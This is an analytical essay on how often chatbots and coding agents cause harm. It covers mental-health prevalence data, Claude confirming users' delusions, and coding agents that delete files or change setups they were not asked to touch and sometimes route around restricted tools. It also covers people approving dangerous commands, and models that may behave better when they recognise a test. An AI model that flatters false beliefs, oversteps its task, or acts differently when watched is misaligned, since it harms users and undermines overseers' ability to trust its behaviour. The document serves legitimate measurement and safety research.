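In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, for example at the expense of their relationships or obligations.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. One person can show signs of more than one problem, so the three groups together make up between 0.15% and 0.37% of users.

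To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched real conversations for matches. The company warns that a system sensitive enough to find a useful share of the real cases will also raise false alarms. When a condition is rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 0.05% of users were planning suicide, and the system caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 0.145% of all users, and more than two-thirds of those would be false alarms.

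OpenAI's post gives no error rates and does not state whether the company corrected for false alarms. The true share could also be higher than 0.15%, since the system cannot find people who keep their plans to themselves.

The rate also depends on whether it is a share of messages or of users. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, while about one user in 670 showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent during the week.

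These estimates are now more than a year old, and OpenAI warned at the time that they might change materially as its methods and users changed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that weekly users had grown to more than 900 million. If the 0.15% share still held, that would be more than 1.35 million people. The update didn't give a new share, and neither did the company's May 2026 account of its safety summaries.

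### Comparing a week with a year

The 1.2 million users were counted because they appeared to be at risk, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Many were probably suicidal before they opened it, and some may have felt better afterwards.

Surveys of the general population give some idea of how many suicidal users to expect. In the US government's annual survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and a little over 1% say they made a plan. Surveys that the World Health Organization coordinated in 21 countries in the 2000s found lower rates, about 2% and 0.6%.

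OpenAI's 0.15% is lower than these figures, but it covers a week and they cover a year. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the share for the year would also be 0.15%. If a completely different group did so each week, the share would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%. The survey figures for plans fall well inside that range, so the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people.

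The figures could describe very similar populations. If 1.3% of users made a plan at some point in the year and each was in that state for six weeks (an invented duration), 0.15% of users would be in it in any given week. But a survey asks everyone, while OpenAI can count only users who bring up the subject, so the figures would match only if nearly all of those users told ChatGPT, which is unlikely. The surveys of adults also leave out the teenagers who use ChatGPT.

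### Why the 91% score doesn't give a number of bad answers

OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released that August. Because the test conversations were difficult, the 9% failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million users got a bad answer each week.

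OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations for the test, so the error rate does not apply to ordinary use. On a similar test about psychosis and mania, the August version of GPT-5 scored 27% and its replacement scored 92%, but the first score doesn't mean that ChatGPT had been mishandling 73% of all such conversations.

The two figures also have different units, since the 91% is a share of test conversations and the 1.2 million is a number of people, who may each have several conversations a week. If just 1% of real conversations included a bad answer, a user who had 20 conversations would have an 18% chance of getting at least one. The number of people who got a bad answer could therefore be lower or higher than 108,000.

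A "bad" answer here is one that does not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines, a much broader category than dangerous advice. The clinicians who helped grade the models agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so experts would not all count the same answers as bad.

OpenAI reported a 65% reduction in the share of real conversations about suicide in which ChatGPT responds badly, but not the share itself. The reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's May 2026 results also omit the scores before and after a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

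### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Anthropic's published figures come closer to measuring what a chatbot did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a user coming to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

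The researchers could not observe what happened in users' lives, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as most technical work, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest. The table gives the rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it. The last row is a risk factor that the researchers graded separately.

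| Type | What a severe case involves | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions, in several areas of life, to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
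| Vulnerable user | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

Some of the severe cases of distorted beliefs closely resemble the allegations about Stein-Erik Soelberg. In one group of conversations, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations often ran to 30 or 50 exchanges, and the users' stories became more elaborate over time. In another group, Claude agreed with users who believed they were prophets or gods.

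But some severe cases don't involve delusions. In one example from Anthropic's summary, a user suspects a rare disease from common symptoms, and Claude confirms the diagnosis without caveats. The rate of one in 1,300 is therefore higher than the rate at which Claude confirms delusions, though the published figures don't show by how much.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had come to hold a false belief (0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100) or had acted against their values (0.018%, about one in 5,600). Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a false belief. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later wrote that they regretted it.

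These figures are the closest thing to a published rate of harm from a chatbot. The researchers point out that they are probably too low, because few users return to tell a chatbot how its advice turned out. But a phrase like "you've opened my eyes" is weak evidence that someone's beliefs have changed permanently.

The grading adds more uncertainty. The model's grade was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but severe cases are so rare that one-level errors can distort their count. If the model wrongly graded 5% of the moderate cases of distorted beliefs as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of the cases graded severe. The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

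Applying the rates to other chatbots is even riskier. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where the researchers found almost no potential for disempowerment. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. A companion app, whose users rarely ask for help with code, could have a much higher average rate even if its model behaved exactly like Claude.

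The figure of one in 1,300 (0.076%) is also easy to confuse with OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude distorted a user's belief or could have done so, whereas OpenAI counted users who seemed to show signs of psychosis or mania, regardless of how ChatGPT replied.

### What users like, and a rising trend

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to others. Users who appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice gave below-average ratings. But those who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it continued to rate the conversations highly, presumably because they still believed it. Training a model on such ratings could therefore reward it for confirming false beliefs, as OpenAI's experience with its flattering update to GPT-4o suggests.

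In the same ratings, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This may not mean Claude got worse. The sample includes only conversations that users chose to rate, so if a better model makes fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about, personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated conversations. People may also have become more willing to discuss private matters with a chatbot. Anthropic writes that it cannot tell these explanations apart.

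### What psychiatrists have recorded

Company data don't show what happens to users after a conversation ends. Doctors can see what happened to a patient, but they usually learn about chatbot use only if someone mentions it.

Researchers at Aarhus University searched more than 10 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variants and misspellings. The notes covered all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note independently and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, most often by reinforcing delusions (11 patients). Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders.

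Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives about one patient in 1,400, but that does not measure the risk to psychiatric patients who use chatbots. The 53,974 include many people who had never used one, and nobody systematically asked the patients about chatbot use, so the researchers missed every case that no one wrote down. Dividing by the 126 patients instead gives 30%, which is probably far too high, because staff are more likely to mention a chatbot when it seems to be causing trouble.

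The number of such notes rose over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the work, thinks part of the increase came from greater awareness among staff, but also believes the study found only "the tip of the iceberg", according to Healthcare in Europe. In Aarhus University's *New research* he advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots. That is sensible advice on this evidence, since caution has little downside. But the notes can't show that a chatbot made anyone worse, because nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without it.

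Individual case reports give more detail but leave the same doubt about cause and effect. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. After six weeks on an antipsychotic drug, he had improved little and had gone from spending a few hours on games and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have sustained his delusions, but someone whose psychosis isn't responding to treatment may also withdraw from other people and turn to a chatbot for company.

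Another report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors, including drugs, and not the main cause.

Reviews of this literature can make it look larger than it is. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* covers 35 studies and finds that delusions, paranoia, emotional dependency and suicidality are the most common harms. It numbers the studies as "cases", although they are not 35 individual patients. They include a 2005 experiment on relationships with computers and a 2018 study of Wysa, a mental health app, both from before ChatGPT. *The Parallel Consultation* is more careful, noting that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but can't establish that it does.

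### How many people use chatbots for company

Far more people use chatbots for company than develop delusions, and researchers have mostly studied whether this use makes people lonelier. The number of companion users depends heavily on the definition. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, about three-quarters had used an AI companion, but only 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. According to *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), from Elon University, 27% of American adult internet users turn to AI for significant emotional or social purposes. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites other surveys in which between a quarter and a half of respondents had used chatbots for their mental health, though some of these surveys covered only people who already used chatbots.

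The largest recent survey, by Gallup, questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had one too.

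### Lonely people and chatbots

Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. A made-up example shows why. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of them use a companion, compared with 26% of the others. That gives 332 users, or 33%, which is about the share Gallup found. Among users, 45% are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. Users are twice as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbots in this example haven't changed how anyone feels.

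The percentages could be the same if chatbots made their users lonely, or if a third factor, such as moving to a new town, left people both lonely and with more free evenings.

A Stanford study of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI has the same problem. Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being, and they tended to have fewer friends and relatives to turn to. The study surveyed people at only one time, so it can't show whether chatbot use was the cause, though Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests it may be.

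Surveying the same people repeatedly can help show whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased tended to become lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

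In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she thinks lonely people may turn to chatbots and become lonelier as a result. But the evidence that chatbots increase loneliness depends on one survey question, and the researchers describe their analyses as exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots may do harm by displacing human company. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily involved with chatbots at the start tended to remain so, and those still heavily involved a year later spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being.

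The effects are very small. A user whose involvement was one standard deviation above average (higher than about 84% of users, if the scores follow a bell curve) had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this route. Nobody would notice a difference that size in one person, though the average could be this small even if a few people were badly affected. The researchers measured time with other people, well-being and later chatbot use in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then talk to a chatbot more. Also, 63% of the original group did not complete the second survey, perhaps including some of those who were doing worst.

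### Evidence that chatbots help

Experiments can avoid the problem of lonely people choosing chatbots, because the researchers decide who uses one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports several studies in which people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the relief was about as great as from talking to a human stranger, and greater than from watching YouTube. The relief seemed to come from feeling heard.

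The review also describes a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness chatbot ended up with better emotional and general well-being than students given no app. Because the comparison group had no app, some of the benefit may have come from expecting to feel better. In another experiment, texting daily with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting another person did. But the people who texted each other had briefly met in person first, which may have given them an advantage.

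An hour with a chatbot may make a lonely person feel better that evening, but a year of such evenings may leave less time for making friends. None of these experiments lasted long enough to rule out such long-term harm. Trials of this size would also probably miss rare but severe harms. If a chatbot caused a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have less than a 10% chance of including even one case.

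In a survey of companion chatbot users by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), many said they got comfort, confidence and good advice from their chatbot, but more than a third said it agreed with them too much. In the Danish records, 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their illness, compared with 38 who may have come to harm.

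Some people say a chatbot helped them through a suicidal crisis. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) list fewer suicidal thoughts among the benefits other researchers have reported. In one such study, a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, about 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

That is about 30 people, and their accounts deserve the same scrutiny as a plaintiff's. They can't know what would have happened without the app, and satisfied users may have been more willing to take part. A survey also can't include anyone who has died. Lawsuits, death investigations and incident databases have the opposite bias, because they can include a suicide that a chatbot may have encouraged but not one that it prevented.

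## What controlled tests show

Session logs record how often an agent did damage, but not how often it had the opportunity. In a test, researchers set the number of opportunities. If they ask an agent to remove a stray file from each of 200 folders and it deletes the wrong file in 24 of them, the failure rate is 12%, and nobody has to guess how many sessions went unreported. Researchers can also give different agents the same tasks, which almost never happens in ordinary use. But the 12% applies only to tasks like those, and the researchers may have picked them because they are hard for agents.

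### Coding agents that do more than the task requires

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,400 small programming tasks built from 115 real software projects. The agent has to write a missing function (a short piece of a program that does one job) in about 3,100 tasks, delete a file or move a function in about 3,200, and run or test a function in about 1,100. Because the tasks are narrow, it is easy to tell when an agent has gone beyond them.

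After each run, software compares the project with the original. If the agent added, changed or deleted a file when the task didn't require it, that counts as a violation. Seven of the study's 11 measures use this kind of direct comparison. For the other four, an LLM judge reads a log of the agent's actions and decides, for example, whether the agent installed software it didn't need. Some of the 11 measures cover ordinary mistakes, such as code that won't run or an unfinished task.

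The researchers tested three programs that turn a model into an agent (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno), each with three models. They also tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the share of runs in which each of three violations occurred.

| Agent | Model | File tasks: deleted a file unasked | File tasks: changed an unrelated file | Running and testing: changed the computer's setup unnecessarily |
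|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | GPT-5 | 24.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| smolagents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| smolagents | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 17.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 16.5% | 2.0% | 16.5% |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0% | 12.5% | 53.0% |
| OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.5% |
| Agno | GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| Agno | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
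| Agno | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 28.0% |

The deletion rates are high partly because two of the four kinds of file task involve deleting something. In one of these, the researchers put a file from another project into a folder and asked the agent to remove whatever didn't belong there. Agents often removed the wrong file because they hadn't checked which files the project used. When the task was to write code, no agent deleted a file unasked in more than 0.5% of runs. The 24% rate for smolagents with GPT-5 is therefore not an estimate of how often developers who use it will lose a file.

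A low rate of harm can also be misleading, because an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to do damage. Agno deleted few files, but it also failed to complete between 70% and 90% of the file tasks, compared with 2% for Claude Code.

The same model behaved very differently in different programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the computer's setup unnecessarily in 53% of runs with OpenHands, 11% with smolagents and 5% with Agno. The table's percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 runs behind each one, so a gap that wide is not chance. A failure rate therefore describes a model and a program together, and a company can't assume that a model with a good record in one product will do as well in another.

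### What cut misbehaviour by half

Do and colleagues then tried to make the agents more careful with a method called CODE-KIT. It gives the agent specialised tools, such as one that edits a single function and cannot change the rest of the file. A separate model reads each task and selects the tools and written rules that suit it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average of the 11 rates fell from 12.8% to 6.1% in smolagents (a 52% cut) and from 18.2% to 12.3% in OpenHands (a 32% cut).

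Much of the 52% reduction has little to do with damage. The largest part, about 43% of it, came from agents more often reading the right files before starting work. Unrequested deletions fell by a quarter in smolagents, from 3.3% to 2.5% of runs, and by 37% in OpenHands. Unnecessary changes to the computer's setup became slightly more common in smolagents.

Written rules alone helped very little. With them, the average rose slightly in smolagents and fell slightly in OpenHands, while unrequested deletions in smolagents rose from 3.3% to 5.0%. This fits Jer Crane's comment after the PocketOS deletion that rules for an agent are only advisory. The specialised tools did not enforce anything either, because agents could still bypass them by using the general file editor and the command line, and sometimes did.

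### Destructive actions in Anthropic's own tests

AI companies test new models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. The companies can use models and tools that outsiders can't, but they also choose which tests to run and report.

Anthropic says destructive behaviour has become much rarer. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes reckless and destructive actions as "substantially reduced" from the previous version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) describes that model as much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given. The company tests for this by running the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, some now based on real incidents.

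An unofficial summary of an earlier card, by hugobowne in *Overview*, puts the rate of destructive actions at 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, down from 25% two generations earlier.

If the summary is right, that is a thirtyfold improvement. The 0.8% rate, or one in 125, is still about 15 times the rate of hard-to-reverse damage in the public coding logs. This doesn't mean Mythos Preview was more dangerous than the agents in those logs, because a test of destructive behaviour has to put the model where it could destroy something, and most coding sessions never do. The improvement is therefore more useful than the rate, although if a company keeps training its models to avoid the failures it tests for, they may improve faster on the test than in customers' projects.

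### How often people catch a dangerous command

Many people rely on permission prompts to stop an agent in time. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code can't show how carefully people read the prompts, so testing that requires a prompt for a command known to be dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but approving the command never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about.

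People rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People let through nearly eight times as many commands as auto mode did.

According to the published counts, the testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and missed 110.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, but the difference is consistent with approval becoming a habit.

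How well this applies to real developers is debatable. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something went wrong. A developer who sees a command that would delete a customer's database has much more reason to stop and read it. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but that figure doesn't separate useful blocks from mistaken ones.

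### Chatbots after a user refuses help

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a well-known early test of chatbots in 2025. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT, then sent the same prompts to the model repeatedly and rated more than half of 1,200 replies as harmful. The result is out of date because OpenAI has since removed GPT-4o, the model used at the time, from ChatGPT. Newer studies examine whole conversations.

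*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. Each conversation began with a message expressing suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. The scripted user declined each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

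All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in their first reply. They differed in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. Eight of the chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

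In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers, and the user said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Claude answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Chatbots that gave up sooner on referring users to outside help were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Adam Raine's parents make a similar allegation about ChatGPT.

However, a chatbot that keeps repeating a referral does not necessarily give better care. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated it, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should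 be, so the averages describe behaviour and are not failure rates.

### Simulated teenagers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured chatbots' safety failures in conversations with simulated teenagers. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and the researchers expanded them into 983 versions in which the teenager reveals more or less, accepts or declines help, or argues when the chatbot sets a limit. An LLM played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, and an LLM judge assessed the conversations against 22 safety criteria.

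The overall failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the researchers used a system prompt (standing instructions) to tell the models that the user was a teenager and ask them to take extra care. Without these instructions, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Failure | Without the instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence, or not addressing it | 54% | 15% |
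| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Not responding properly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not responding properly to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The instructions helped most with behaviour they explicitly discouraged, but they did not help the chatbots detect a risk that the teenager only hinted at. The difference between hinted and stated risk also explains why chatbots referred almost every user in Nepal and colleagues' study, where the script stated the suicidal thoughts openly, but missed half of the cases in another.

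In tests without the instructions, failures on substance misuse and mental health diagnosis each rose by about 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a limit.

For the 43.3% figure, Mock and colleagues count a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of the scenario's roughly nine versions, so the figure is not the share of conversations that went wrong. A chatbot that failed each version independently 6% of the time would fail at least one of nine about 43% of the time. The true rate per conversation is higher than 6% because failures cluster in the hard scenarios. In the comparison between accepting and declining help, the failure rates without the instructions were 19.9% and 23.7%.

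The judge adds some uncertainty. It matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of ratings, but most of those ratings were about whether a criterion applied at all. Agreement was only moderate on the 58 ratings that concerned the quality of a reply.

Scoring rules can also hide failures. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a conversation gets a "green" rating if the judge finds no harmful behaviour, even if the chatbot didn't offer adequate support.

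### How simulated users differ from real ones

The scenarios in these studies are much more dangerous than an average conversation, which raises the failure rates, though the use of simulated users may lower them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users reveal more about themselves than real people do, are easier to satisfy and give more positive feedback, so a chatbot can look better with them than it would in practice. Clinicians rated SAFE-Teen's simulated teenager as mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked its messages.

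SAFE-Teen's test conversations are also much shorter than some real ones. They stop after 20 exchanges, whereas Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT about his supposed discovery for three weeks. A short test can't measure how far safeguards weaken over that time.

Both studies also reached the models through their APIs, without the instructions and safeguards that companies add to their own apps. Those additions can matter a great deal. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Mythos 5, had got worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on its own website. That change doesn't automatically protect people who use the model through another company's product.

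### Company scores on self-harm

Companies often report close to perfect scores when they test their own models on self-harm. *Protecting well being of users*, an unofficial copy of an Anthropic page, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% on single messages that involved a clear risk. The 2026 studies show that such messages are the easiest case.

More recent results show little progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz saw no improvement in that model's scores on mental health and self-harm.

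OpenAI has also tried to measure changes in real conversations. On self-harm and suicide, it found no clear change for the faster version of GPT-5.1 and an improvement for the version that reasons before answering, but it warned that both estimates had low statistical confidence. A large part of the appeal of controlled tests is that researchers can include as many of these rare conversations as they want.

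### Models that recognise a test, and results that age

A model may behave differently if it can tell that a situation is artificial. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints" of this, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the scores will understate failures in real use, and nobody yet knows how much to adjust them.

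Test results also go out of date within months. The coding models that Do and colleagues tested all date from 2025, and Anthropic alone has released several generations since. Six of the 17 chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' study came out while it was under way.

Newer models can be worse on some measures, so results from older models may understate the harm from newer ones. Nepal and colleagues compared two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and in all five the newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, the average number of times this advice had to be refused before the chatbot stopped giving it fell by about half.

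## From counts to failure rates

A test produces a failure rate, but only for tasks that researchers chose. Databases and public complaints come from ordinary use, but they produce only counts. Getting from a count to a rate means separating four things that affect it:

*reported incidents = amount of use × failure rate × share of failures that do harm × share of harms reported*

Suppose developers run 10 million sessions with an agent in a year. The agent deletes something it shouldn't in one session out of 1,000, one in ten of these deletions does real harm, and one in 100 harmed developers reports it publicly. That makes 10,000 deletions, 1,000 harms and 10 reports. An agent that failed ten times as often would also produce 10 reports if only one in 1,000 harmed developers reported it, so we can't tell from the number of reports alone which agent is safer.

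### What researchers know about each factor

Companies know how much people use their agents, but they usually publish only the number of users. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). To combine that figure with a failure rate per session in the equation, an outsider would also need to know how many sessions each user ran.

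Logs and tests can measure the failure rate, though only for the developers or tasks they cover.

The share of failures that do harm depends largely on the system around the agent. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) treats this share as the chance that a faulty action goes ahead before anyone stops it. Railway lowered that chance for its customers by adding a 48-hour delay to deletions, without making agents less likely to make mistakes. Halving this share prevents as much harm as halving the failure rate, and it may be easier.

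Srivastava and Sah apply their model to Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They divide the loss by an assumed maximum loss of $500 million, then by 0.9, their estimate of how automated the system was, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 98% per release. But they chose this release because it had failed. A failure rate also depends on how many releases went well, which can't be learned from one accident.

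The factors must also describe the same group of users. The share of severe failures among the GitHub complaints, for example, would be far too high if applied to the public coding logs. This problem doesn't arise within the logs, because failure and harm are measured in the same sessions.

For chatbots, the third factor is much harder to measure. Researchers can estimate how often a chatbot confirms a user's delusion, but they would also have to know how often the user would have been all right without that confirmation.

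Of the equation's factors, researchers know least about the share of harms that get reported, because nobody has measured how many cases get through the six filters between an event and a public database. The equation also covers only incidents that involve a failure, so anyone applying it to a database's total has to remove the other incidents first.

### Did agents get worse between October and March?

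The study of posts on X counted 4.9 times as many incidents in its last month as in its first. It counted misbehaviour whether or not harm resulted, so the third factor, the share of failures that do harm, can't explain the rise. The rise could come from changes in use, the failure rate or reporting.

The number of posts that passed the first screening by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a rough guide to reporting, rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. If users also became 1.7 times as likely to post about a failure, the number of failures rose about 2.9-fold, and the failure rate went up only if use grew less than 2.9-fold.

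No published figure covers the use of all agents over those months, but there are several partial ones. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that 15–19% of GitHub projects showed traces of a coding agent in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a sample of 128,018 projects that the share was 22–29% by 21 February. That is a 1.5-fold rise, and the dates fit the X study well. But this measure counts a project once, even if its developers go from using an agent once a month to using it all day.

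Measures of how much work agents do grew faster. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched for commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had marked as their own. In projects with at least one such commit, the agents' share of activity rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. Codex's weekly users tripled in the first weeks of 2026, while its usage in tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) rose fivefold, according to Fast Company's *Inside OpenAI's fast-growing Codex*. Fortune (2026) reported that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users by early March. Anthropic announced in February that weekly users of Claude Code had doubled since 1 January.

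The last column of the table shows the 2.86-fold rise in failures divided by each measure of growth. A result above 1 means the failure rate rose.

| Measure of use | Period | Growth | Change in failures per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub projects with traces of an agent | Mid-October to 21 February | 1.5-fold | × 1.9 |
| Weekly users of Claude Code | 1 January to mid-February | 2-fold | × 1.4 |
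| Weekly users of Codex | First weeks of 2026 | 3-fold | × 1.0 |
| Agents' share of commits | December to March | 4.2-fold | × 0.7 |
| Codex tokens | First weeks of 2026 | 5-fold | × 0.6 |

So the failure rate may have nearly doubled or fallen by 40%, depending on the measure of use. Commits and tokens are probably the best measures, because an agent that does more work has more chances to go wrong. Both suggest the rate fell. All the measures except the first start after the X study did. If use was already growing in late 2025, they understate the growth and make the change in the failure rate look worse than it was.

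The fast-growing measures may overstate growth, though. Newer models can use many more tokens on the same task, which raises measured use without adding as many chances to do damage. The totals in Khosravani and Mockus's study also suggest slower growth than the share of commits does. Claude Code's marked commits rose 1.7-fold, from about 106,000 a month between its launch in March 2025 and that autumn to about 177,000 a month from December to April.

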